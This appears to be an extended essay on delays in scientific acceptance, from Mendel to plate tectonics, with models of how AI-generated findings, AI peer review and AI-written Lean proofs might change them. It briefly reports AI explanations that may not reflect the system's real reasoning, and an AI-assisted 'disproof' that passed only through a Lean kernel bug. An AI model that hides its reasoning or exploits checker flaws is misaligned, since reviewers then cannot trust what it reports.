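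The obstacle went back to the 1870s, when the botanist Ferdinand Cohn concluded that each kind of bacterium had a fixed form and classed bacteria as *Schizomycetes*, or "fission fungi". The name implied that they reproduced only by splitting in two. Robert Koch introduced a simple way of growing pure cultures in 1881, and bacteriologists became very afraid of contamination. If a culture seemed to change, they assumed it was contaminated. Research on variation in bacteria became known for error, so few people wanted to do it.

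The division of labour between disciplines made this worse. Bacteriologists mainly studied disease, while geneticists worked with larger organisms whose offspring they could easily examine. Martinus Beijerinck in Delft, the friend who may have sent Mendel's paper to de Vries, was best placed to investigate. He rejected the belief that bacteria never vary, knew the work on plant hybrids and had developed ways to grow only the microbes he wanted. But he too believed that bacteria reproduced only by fission, so he had no reason to look for another form of reproduction.

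Browning had used drug resistance to mark bacteria by 1908, and Zuckerman and Lederberg consider the experiment technically feasible from then on. Lederberg and Tatum used nutritional needs as their markers. They mixed two strains of *Escherichia coli*, each unable to make certain nutrients that the other could make, and spread the mixture on a medium without those nutrients. Neither strain could grow there alone, so any colonies that grew had combined working genes from both. Lederberg arrived at Yale in March 1946, and they saw the result in early May.

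The 38-year delay between 1908 and 1946 is weaker evidence than it appears that the necessary knowledge existed before scientists were ready to use it. Only about 5 per cent of *E. coli* strains show the effect with the 1946 technique. A scientist who tried ten strains at random would have had a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing, and a few such failures might have strengthened the belief that bacteria had no sex.

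New knowledge also made the question of whether bacteria have sex seem more important. In the 1930s biologists began to treat sex as something that had evolved, and so to wonder how simple organisms managed without it. Beadle and Tatum's 1941 work on bread mould connected genes with the chemistry of microbes. Avery's 1944 result raised the question of how genes might move between bacteria, and by July 1945 Lederberg had a detailed plan. Geneticists would probably have understood his discovery in the 1930s, as Zuckerman and Lederberg claim, but the case that they would have understood it in 1908 is much weaker.

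A delay can end without an opponent dying or a missing fact being found. Zuckerman and Lederberg mention Linus Pauling, who said there was no reason he could not have found the alpha helix, a common structure in proteins, eleven years earlier with a few hours' work. He had been busy with problems that seemed more important.

### The three waits side by side

The table divides each of the three famous waits into the time before the missing piece arrived and the time after it.

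| Case | What was missing | What arrived | Publication to arrival | Arrival to general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel, 1866 | A reason to study inheritance one trait at a time | Theories of separate hereditary particles, by 1889 | 23 years | About 11 years, to 1900 |
| Avery, 1944 | Evidence that DNA differs between species | Chargaff's measurements of the bases, by 1950 | 6 years | 2 years by Stent's end date, 11 or more by Cobb's |
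| Wegener, 1912 | A record of movement in the sea floor | Confirmation of the magnetic stripes, 1966 | 54 years | Less than 5 years |

Almost all of Wegener's wait, and about two thirds of Mendel's, came before the new evidence. Mendel's last column includes some years in which the right people had not found his paper. It also ends when botanists took up the work, although biologists went on arguing about how widely his laws applied. Avery's case is ambiguous because historians disagree about when the wait ended.

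The date when the missing evidence arrived is also partly the historian's choice. A historian who already knows when scientists accepted a result tends to look for the missing evidence just before that date, which makes the last stage look short. The evidence for moving continents could instead be dated to the late 1950s, when magnetism in old rocks was measured. Acceptance then took about ten years, long enough for turnover among scientists to have played a larger part. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports that these measurements converted Runcorn, who had made many of them, but not most geologists, who did not know the method. The geologists' delay looks more like a lack of expertise than a refusal to believe, and it ended when evidence arrived that they could judge for themselves.

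Even with the earlier date, the last stage was much shorter than the one before it. Specialists who had done without a result for decades took it up fairly quickly once they could see how to use it, and the tests of age suggest that many of them were not young. This is strong evidence against Planck's principle as a general account of how such delays end.

Explaining a delay by missing knowledge does not clear scientists of responsibility for it, because somebody has to look for that knowledge, as Chargaff did after Avery's result. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* gives a mundane reason why so few American geologists looked for the missing evidence on continental drift. Few of them did research in the Southern Hemisphere, so they had not had to deal with the problem that the theory explained.

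## Whether AI-generated findings would wait in the same way

Specialists took up the results of Mendel, Avery and Wegener fairly quickly once the missing knowledge arrived, so most of the delay came before that. AI systems might shorten such waits by finding missing knowledge sooner, but they would also give specialists many more findings to take up, which could lengthen the waits.

### The speed of a chain

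Suppose that nobody can start on a discovery until science has absorbed the one before it. Each discovery takes *d* years to make and *a* years to absorb. If AI makes discovery *s* times faster and leaves absorption as it was, each link in the chain takes *d*/*s* + *a* years instead of *d* + *a*, and the whole chain speeds up by

(*d* + *a*) / (*d*/*s* + *a*)

If discovery takes four years and absorption two, each link in the chain takes six years. Making discovery ten times faster cuts this to 2.4 years, so the chain runs 2.5 times as fast. Making it a hundred times faster raises the speed-up only to 2.9. However fast discovery becomes, each link still takes at least two years, so the speed-up never exceeds 3. Computer engineers apply the same formula, Amdahl's law, to programs in which only some steps can run faster.

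After the tenfold improvement, further gains come mostly from shortening the absorption lag. Halving that lag to one year would raise the speed-up from 2.5 to 4.3, while doubling the speed of discovery again would raise it only to 2.7.

The formula applies only where discoveries depend on one another. If a thousand teams work on unrelated problems, a two-year lag delays every result by two years but does not reduce the number that arrive each year.

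### Queues

The formula also uses a fixed two-year wait for absorption, however many findings there are. Limited capacity causes a delay that grows with the backlog. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive every year and experts can absorb 200. The backlog grows by 800 a year, and after five years it holds 4,000 findings, or 20 years' work. If the experts take the findings in order, one that arrives then will wait 20 years, even if it takes only a week to understand.

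Extra staff shorten the wait for work to begin, but they don't speed up steps that take a fixed time. Ten times as many biologists can look after ten times as many cell cultures, but the cells will not grow any faster.

Being selective also shortens a queue. If the experts can pick out the 200 best findings, science may lose little by ignoring the other 800. But if judging a finding takes a tenth as long as absorbing it, judging all 1,000 uses up half the experts' time, and they can absorb only 100. With 2,000 findings a year, judging would take all their time.

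*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a hypothetical queue of AI-generated proposals. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment, and simulations cut these to 40. The research programme chooses six to make, but only two fit the instrument's schedule. Another 10,000 proposals would not increase the number of samples measured.

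### Co-Scientist and the pace of the laboratory

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, thinks much of science will soon be in this position. According to its *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI agents (language models that can plan and use tools) have made ideas easy to produce, while the tests that could refute them remain slow and expensive. Two of the paper's examples involve Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

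José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, led a team that spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Some of the DNA involved travels between bacteria in virus-like particles. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the team found in 2023 that this DNA can build the head of a particle but not the tail it needs to infect anything. They had yet to discover that the DNA takes tails from unrelated viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a borrowed tail can carry the DNA into a new species.

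Penadés gave Co-Scientist the question in 2024, before his team had published the answer. Within two days the system returned five explanations ranked by priority, and the first was the one his team had confirmed.

Comparing two days with a decade overstates the system's advantage, because the decade included the experiments that showed the explanation to be right. Penadés has also said that the pieces of the answer were already in print, in different places, so the case resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. He could accept the system's answer at once only because his own laboratory had the evidence. Anyone else would have had five plausible suggestions to test. The team chose a question it had already answered because, as *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* explains, an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate.

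Gary Peltz, at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped liver cells to regenerate. Five drugs are too few to prove much, since chance alone would put both effective drugs on Co-Scientist's list three times in ten. Penadés and Peltz both co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper, so neither case is an outside test.

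Google DeepMind mostly uses "validation" to mean experiments, and a cell line takes the same time to grow however readily specialists would accept the result. This time belongs to *d* in the formula, because there is no result to accept until the experiment ends. If one of the four years of discovery is experimental time that AI cannot shorten, speeding up the other three tenfold leaves 3.3 years per link, and the chain runs only 1.8 times as fast.

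Automated laboratories would shorten the queue for experiments, and Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more of them. It concedes that they suit only some fields and that chemical reactions take as long in them as in any other laboratory.

Scientists also need time to read, referee and argue about a finding before they accept it. *Nature* received *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026) on 20 March 2025 and accepted it on 11 May 2026, nearly fourteen months later. Few people had to wait that long to use the work, though. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) had already cited the system as evidence that AI can produce hypotheses quickly.

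Cornelio and colleagues think the pace of discovery will stay limited as long as experts have to check hypotheses by hand. Mathematicians can hand some of this work to a proof checker, but natural science has no agreed set of axioms to check against, and even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, adds that physics, biology and medicine test claims in different ways, so no single method of checking would work for all of them.

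### Whether people need to understand a result

Even when a result has passed its tests, people may have to understand it before they will fund work on it, teach it or apply it. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend the value of human understanding while assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They call a finding verified if accepted methods have confirmed it, and understood if members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it.

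If AI produces verified findings faster than people can study them, the share that people understand falls. With the numbers used above, people would understand 20 per cent of each year's findings, or 10 per cent if output doubled. Heidari and Mohseni think this is dangerous because a society that cannot explain what it relies on cannot notice when it has gone wrong. An AI system that has been accurate so far may fail in a new area, and they want a check that does not depend entirely on AI.

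Their argument is mainly about what science is for, and it does not imply that every finding must wait. They accept that doctors can use a treatment that has worked in clinical trials before anyone knows why it works, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. So a lack of understanding would delay teaching much more than treatment.

The next piece of research might also have to wait if funders and universities adopted the rules that Heidari and Mohseni propose. A named researcher would have to answer for each question that a team pursued, and the team would have to disclose when its paper relied on a finding nobody understood. People would then remain a required step in research by choice, even if AI could do it well without them. Heidari and Mohseni would let a community suspend the requirement when the stakes are exceptional, for example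 if a faster result would save many lives.

People may also be unable to understand some findings, even when they want to. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-generated theories will become hard for people to evaluate or even comprehend. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) treats this as a problem of translating machine discoveries into a vocabulary that human scientists recognise and value. Ravi observes in a March 2026 note that far less investment goes into this translation than into generating results and formally verifying them.

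According to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), even an AI system's clear explanation of a result may not reflect how it reached that result, so a reviewer can approve the explanation without having checked the reasoning. Human authors can mislead reviewers too, but they risk their reputations by doing so.

### Research that does not wait for people

Human specialists need to absorb a finding only if they are going to take the next step. If AI systems take it instead, each part of the absorption lag could shrink. A system that reads every available paper would miss few results because they were obscure. Other systems could rerun an analysis or look for flaws in an argument within hours, and they would have no careers invested in the old theory. They could also search for the kind of connection that Stent thought was missing in Avery's case. Because they could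 use the result without waiting for anyone to agree, *a* would fall towards zero within a chain of such systems.

People would still have to accept the final result, but not each discovery leading to it. At six years per discovery, a chain of five would take people 30 years. If AI speeds up discovery tenfold and people absorb every result, the chain takes 12 years. If they absorb only the last, it takes four. The table gives the time for discoveries within the chain, with and without experiments that AI cannot speed up.

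| Assumption | Years per link | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All discovery is ten times faster, and people absorb each link | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| As above, but one year of experiments stays the same | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| All discovery is ten times faster, and nobody waits for people | 0.4 | 15 |
| As above, but one year of experiments stays the same | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Removing the time humans take to absorb findings makes more difference than any speedup in discovery could. The fixed year of experiments also matters far more in the lower half of the table, where it makes up most of the remaining time.

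DeBardeleben describes a field that may already work somewhat like this. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest possible network in which each point has at most a given number of connections and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of these limits. Its 2026 log lists 192 replacements by 7 October, across 80 of the 126 combinations, an average of more than two each in about nine months. A computer can check a new network exactly, so specialists have nothing to dispute. DeBardeleben cautions that the log for earlier years is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was responsible.

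Records of this kind are unusually easy to absorb, though. A new network only has to be larger than the last one, and someone can beat the record without knowing how the earlier network was found. Finding a better network is also a much smaller change than replacing one theory of the gene with another.

### Forecasts of a compressed century

The best-known early forecast of this kind is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He estimated that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

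He did not predict a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and researchers must learn from one before designing the next. He also listed human constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, as limits, though he expected AI to find ways around many of them eventually. He thought trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and pointed out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months.

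The formula shows how much his forecast depends on discoveries being independent. If each discovery in a chain depended on the one before it and took four years, running the chain ten times as fast would require absorption to take no more than about five months per link, even if discovery took no time at all. Amodei avoids this limit by holding that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

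He also thinks more intelligence would fix some slow acceptance, since promising work has often waited years for support from other scientists. He cites CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, as one example of a discovery that people could have made earlier. He writes that scientists had known of the natural system in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it. However, no experiment showed that it was part of the bacteria's immune system until 2007. For about 20 of those years, scientists lacked experimental knowledge that reading and reasoning alone might not have supplied.

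In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In their model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or 10,000-fold after allowing for experiments and equipment. They expect research effort to grow well beyond that once AI matches human researchers.

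A margin like that helps if extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, but it can't shorten a fixed wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse's other replies to this objection are better. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development lagged. AI researchers could also mine old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. This last point has some historical support, since Chargaff's measurements and the *Eltanin*'s magnetic profile each did more to change specialists' minds than years of argument had.

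MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect people to speed up along with technology. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They are worried about political decisions, but the same limit applies to referees and grant committees, so human acceptance of new findings may not keep pace.

### Where the two sides disagree

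The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what the word "progress" means. Heidari and Mohseni regard a finding that nobody understands as only potential progress, while MacAskill and Moorhouse count new technology as progress whether or not people understand the science behind it.

Amodei's forecast depends most on how much research consists of chains in which each step requires the one before. Nobody in this debate has measured that share, and he relies on his experience as a biologist. The earlier sections include examples of both dependent and independent research. Avery could not have identified the transforming substance as DNA if Griffith had not first discovered transformation, while researchers dating lavas on land and crews surveying the sea floor worked separately until Vine and Matthews's hypothesis connected their results.

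The two sides also disagree about how far AI systems can check one another, which matters because errors accumulate along a chain of findings. If each finding has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 20 has only about a 36 per cent chance of containing no error. A checker that catches nine errors in ten, without rejecting anything sound, raises this to about 90 per cent. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the discoverer and catches only half the errors, the figure is about 60 per cent.

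DeBardeleben warns that models with similar training data can agree on the same mistake. In an experiment described in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. This suggests that the models are not very independent, though they may still catch each other's errors. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using markets to direct resources to research that goes against the consensus. Such markets could help the next Wegener if they could distinguish sound unorthodox ideas from unsound ones.

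Some evidence suggests that AI checks on data can be good. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Robin, a research system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, analysed two kinds of biological data, and that human analysts then confirmed its conclusions from the same raw data. But the papers on Robin and Co-Scientist both recommend better access to negative and unpublished results. AI systems cannot read about failures that nobody published, so they would probably repeat some of them.

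People also disagree about how much of the remaining delay is due to measurements that nobody has made. DeBardeleben accepts that capable agents should make it easier to choose questions and judge evidence, since both involve reasoning, but notes that a model cannot use a measurement that does not exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations and old data to fill many such gaps. The answer probably differs by field. Simulations are already useful in materials science, but in 1950 no simulation could have produced the proportions of the four bases in DNA from different species.

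Finally, the two sides expect people to give AI different amounts of authority. In software, an AI system can build on a finding as soon as it has checked it, but it needs permission to spend a grant, book a telescope or give a drug to a patient. Nature Asia reports that the Robin and Co-Scientist teams both say a scientist would always be involved, and that the treatments Robin's work suggests would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. DeBardeleben notes that having people review every step would remove much of the advantage of using agents. He would let agents run low-risk experiments on their own, have a separate review decide which results count as evidence, and move that boundary as the agents' record improves.

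## Whether more papers slow the acceptance of new ideas

If specialists can absorb only so many findings a year, each one will take longer to be absorbed as more are published. Scientific output has been growing for more than a century, so if attention is the limit, large fields should already take up new ideas less readily than small ones.

### Citations in growing fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined whether more papers slow the acceptance of new ideas, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They divided the papers into 241 subjects and measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

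Citations became more unequal as fields grew. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited papers received a growing share of citations, while the least-cited half received a shrinking share.

| Papers published that year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% | Share to the top 1% | Share to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
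| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger subjects. Chu and Evans compared the order of each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order the next, using a correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation rose from 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. Part of this rise may occur because only a few citations separate the top papers in a small subject, so chance reorders them more easily.

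In the largest subjects, the most-cited papers kept their yearly citations, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent lost about 17 per cent of theirs each year. As a subject grew, a new paper became less likely ever to reach the top 0.1 per cent by citations. The share of papers that were at all disruptive fell from 49 per cent when a subject published 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent when it published 100,000.

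These results do not quite show that absorption takes longer. For papers from 1980 that reached the top 0.1 per cent, the median time to get there was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a subject with 100,000. A paper in a small subject could gather readers slowly as people found it in each other's reference lists, but one in a very large subject tended to succeed at once or not at all. An idea that few people understand at first needs the slow route, so losing that route would do most harm to the work that Stent called premature.

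### Overloaded readers or mature fields

Chu and Evans argue that when too many papers appear, overloaded referees and readers stop weighing each on its merits and classify it by its relation to papers they already know. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of those papers and avoiding ideas that are hard to present that way. On this account, unlike Stent's, scientists may neglect a result that they could have connected to accepted knowledge given more time.

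Chu and Evans's other mechanism is competition between new ideas. When several new ideas arrive together, each may win a few followers without any of them changing the field. A sandpile behaves similarly. If sand falls one grain at a time and the pile settles after each, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If the sand falls quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

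The main alternative explanation is that large fields are mature. A young field tries many directions until it settles on a productive set of ideas, which then attract more researchers. Age would explain both a field's size and its stable list of top papers. Chu and Evans admit that they cannot rule this out directly, but they try to separate size from age in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. With the subject and calendar year held constant, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did.

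Size still has an effect, but a much smaller one than the raw comparison suggests. The rise from 0.25 to 0.74 covers two tenfold increases in size, or about 0.25 for each. On those figures, size accounts for a little over a third of the difference between small and large subjects.

A second check compared each author's citations as the field grew. In electrical and electronic engineering, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1 per cent when the field was ten times larger. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when the author first published. Veterans therefore changed their habits along with everyone else, which fits overload better than a change of generation. However, citations do not record what anybody read, so reader overload remains an inference.

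According to a blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021), new tools are an exception to this slowdown because a small laboratory can easily test whether they work. CRISPR and deep learning both spread quickly through very large fields. If this explanation is right, publishing more papers mostly slows the acceptance of ideas that are hard to check.

### The argument that AI could slow science

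The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They point out that scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. If attention limits progress, tools that produce papers faster will not speed it up.

One of their measures is how recent Nobel-winning discoveries are. Of the discoveries that won a prize in 1970, 90 per cent had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50 per cent in 2015. They suggest that major discoveries have become rarer or that people take longer to recognise them. A third possibility is that more work now deserves a prize. Because the number of prizes is fixed, a backlog would then build up even if specialists accepted every discovery at once.

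Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI could slow science for reasons unrelated to attention. Errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and researchers waste time when they build on those papers. Better predictions can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits.

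Their best example for absorption comes from the mathematician William Thurston. As a graduate student he proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject, although Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained. His papers were hard for newcomers to follow, and since mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, there seemed little left to gain. Everyone accepted his results, but fewer and fewer people could use them. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 could have a similar effect on a much larger scale.

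A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, whereas the AI leaders it criticises were predicting what very different future systems would do. This is a good answer to the point about errors, since better systems might make fewer of them. It is weaker on the point about attention, because referees' time is limited and better models would help only if AI also did much of the reading and checking.

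Others dispute that progress has slowed. The index of disruptiveness may have fallen because citation habits changed. Also, AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not count as disruptive by that index. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every measure has faults but rely on several that show the same trend.

Another possibility is that the easy discoveries have already been made. The growth in papers would then be a result of the slowdown, and an AI system that could solve harder problems would be the right way to address it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that new instruments and new fields keep creating easy problems. That is true of molecular biology and computer science, but it does not show that the supply of easy problems keeps up with the growing number of researchers.

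### Submissions since ChatGPT

The most detailed record of how language models have affected a journal comes from *Organization Science*, which publishes management research. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and scored their abstracts with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

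Submissions were 42 per cent higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, and papers with signs of AI writing accounted for nearly all of the rise. The papers also became harder to read. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the earlier period includes a year of its use. The table gives outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| Pangram's AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
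|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a lot of AI writing did much worse in editorial decisions. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the effect of AI was no longer statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that AI mostly helped people with weak papers submit more of them, and did not make good papers worse. AI writing rose more steeply at business schools that had increased their output most after a ranking by publication counts appeared in 2005, which suggests that career incentives contributed to the rise.

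To cope, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, so the load on each editor and reviewer stayed level or fell. Weak papers still used up reviewers' time. Of the papers sent for review, about one in five with a score below 30 per cent was invited to revise, compared with about one in eight with a higher score. These figures show more submissions and more unpaid work, but they do not show that good papers waited longer. The articles the journal published were still overwhelmingly written by people.

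Some conferences have grown faster. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its committee kept up, nearly tripling to over 28,000 people, but expanding so quickly brings in less experienced reviewers. Gartenberg and colleagues report a 75 per cent rise at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, between 2023 and 2025. AI is also a booming subject, so neither figure shows how much of the growth came from AI writing tools.

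The content of papers may be changing too. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences for claims that something had no effect. The share of papers without any such claim had been falling before ChatGPT's release and rose afterwards. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the rise. If it did, the effect on how science absorbs new results could be serious, because specialists use null results to discard false claims and would have fewer null results to weigh against a growing number of positive ones.

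### Reviews written by AI

Referees, like authors, use AI tools. Pangram analysed every review for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, after complaints about the reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that AI wrote 15,899 reviews in full and contributed to more than half of all reviews.

Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in finding a problem, but its control is reassuring. The program labelled none of the human reviews from ICLR 2022 as fully AI-generated. *Organization Science* used the same company's software, so an error in it could affect both sets of figures. ICLR gave no estimate of its own. Its organisers said they would use detection programs only to pick out reviews for people to check, and would penalise reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references.

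AI-assisted reviews tend to be lenient. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an estimate that at least 15.8 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were written with AI help. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. If the AI help caused the difference, it leaves more of the filtering to readers.

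AI reviewers may also be worse than human reviewers at sorting papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 per cent of the time. These figures measure agreement with the conference's decisions, which people based partly on those same scores, so they do not show who judged the science better.

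Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did. The difference was small in the real reviews and much larger when the team had AI agents review 60 of the papers. More than a fifth of one model's reviews used the same words to question how the method handled something. An unorthodox paper often depends on one referee in three or four seeing its point, and it loses that chance if all the reviews say much the same thing.

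### AI that finds errors

A carefully built system can do better than a referee who pastes a paper into a chatbot. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system examined each paper in stages, ran code to test the mathematics, searched the web for related work and then criticised its own draft review. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

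Biswas and colleagues, who ran the pilot, received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems and to contain technical errors themselves. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found a problem that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

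Only 13.8 per cent of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The survey was voluntary and recorded opinions, so it cannot show whether the conference accepted fewer faulty papers. The AI reviews also did not save anyone work, because they replaced no human reviewer. In an earlier trial at ICLR 2025, described by Baumann and colleagues, AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers, and 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

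AI could also help by choosing which findings deserve a specialist's time. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Existing AI judges did little better than chance at predicting which of two ideas a scientist would rate as more novel. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings was right 69 per cent of the time in biology. For comparison, two people reviewing the same pair of conference papers agreed on which was better about 61 per cent of the time.

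A filter like this could shorten the queue, but it would learn the raters' prejudices along with their judgement. Raters preferred ideas like their own and thought them more likely to be true. Senior scientists were less willing than others to adopt the AI's ideas, even though they did not rate them as worse. A model trained on such preferences would probably rank the most unfamiliar findings last.

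There is less evidence that AI can speed up the reproduction of published results. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that use AI to search papers for mistakes, and their own benchmarks for agents that try to reproduce papers, but they give no success rates. They also note that even better models could not rerun an analysis without its data. Researchers had promised to share the data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers, but never did so for 93 per cent of them.

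## What happened to AI-written proofs in 2026

In most sciences, laboratories and referees limit how fast specialists can accept a result. In mathematics, a computer can do part of the checking, so specialists can accept a result long before the field absorbs it, and researchers can time the two steps separately. AI-written proofs provided test cases in the autumn of 2026.

### What Lean checks

The kernel, a small part of the Lean program, checks that every step of a proof written in Lean follows from earlier ones by basic rules of logic. Proofs can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that have already passed this check. Someone who cannot yet prove a step can type "sorry" and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains. A finished proof contains no "sorry".

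Translating a proof into Lean used to take so long that few people tried. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, from August 2025, the Bonn mathematician Floris van Doorn says that translating a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, on a grant lasting several years. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Anthropic's AI model Claude finished the project in eleven days, using about 14 million lines of code.

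Lean cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives an example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026). A project on prime numbers needed an inequality containing the term *n*^(3/2), and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, proved the Lean version very quickly. But Lean had treated 3/2 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 1, so AlphaProof had proved a different inequality. Tao thought the fault was probably his, for not reviewing the statement carefully enough.

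Lean's kernel can also contain errors. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a kernel bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to prove a contradiction, and the developers posted a fix an hour after his report. The developers' account appears in a post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

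Even when the statement is right and the kernel is sound, a successful check shows only that the theorem follows from the assumptions, not why it is true or where else the method might work.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks, roughly, whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), OpenAI's proof shows that the flow of a fluid under a smooth external force can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof.

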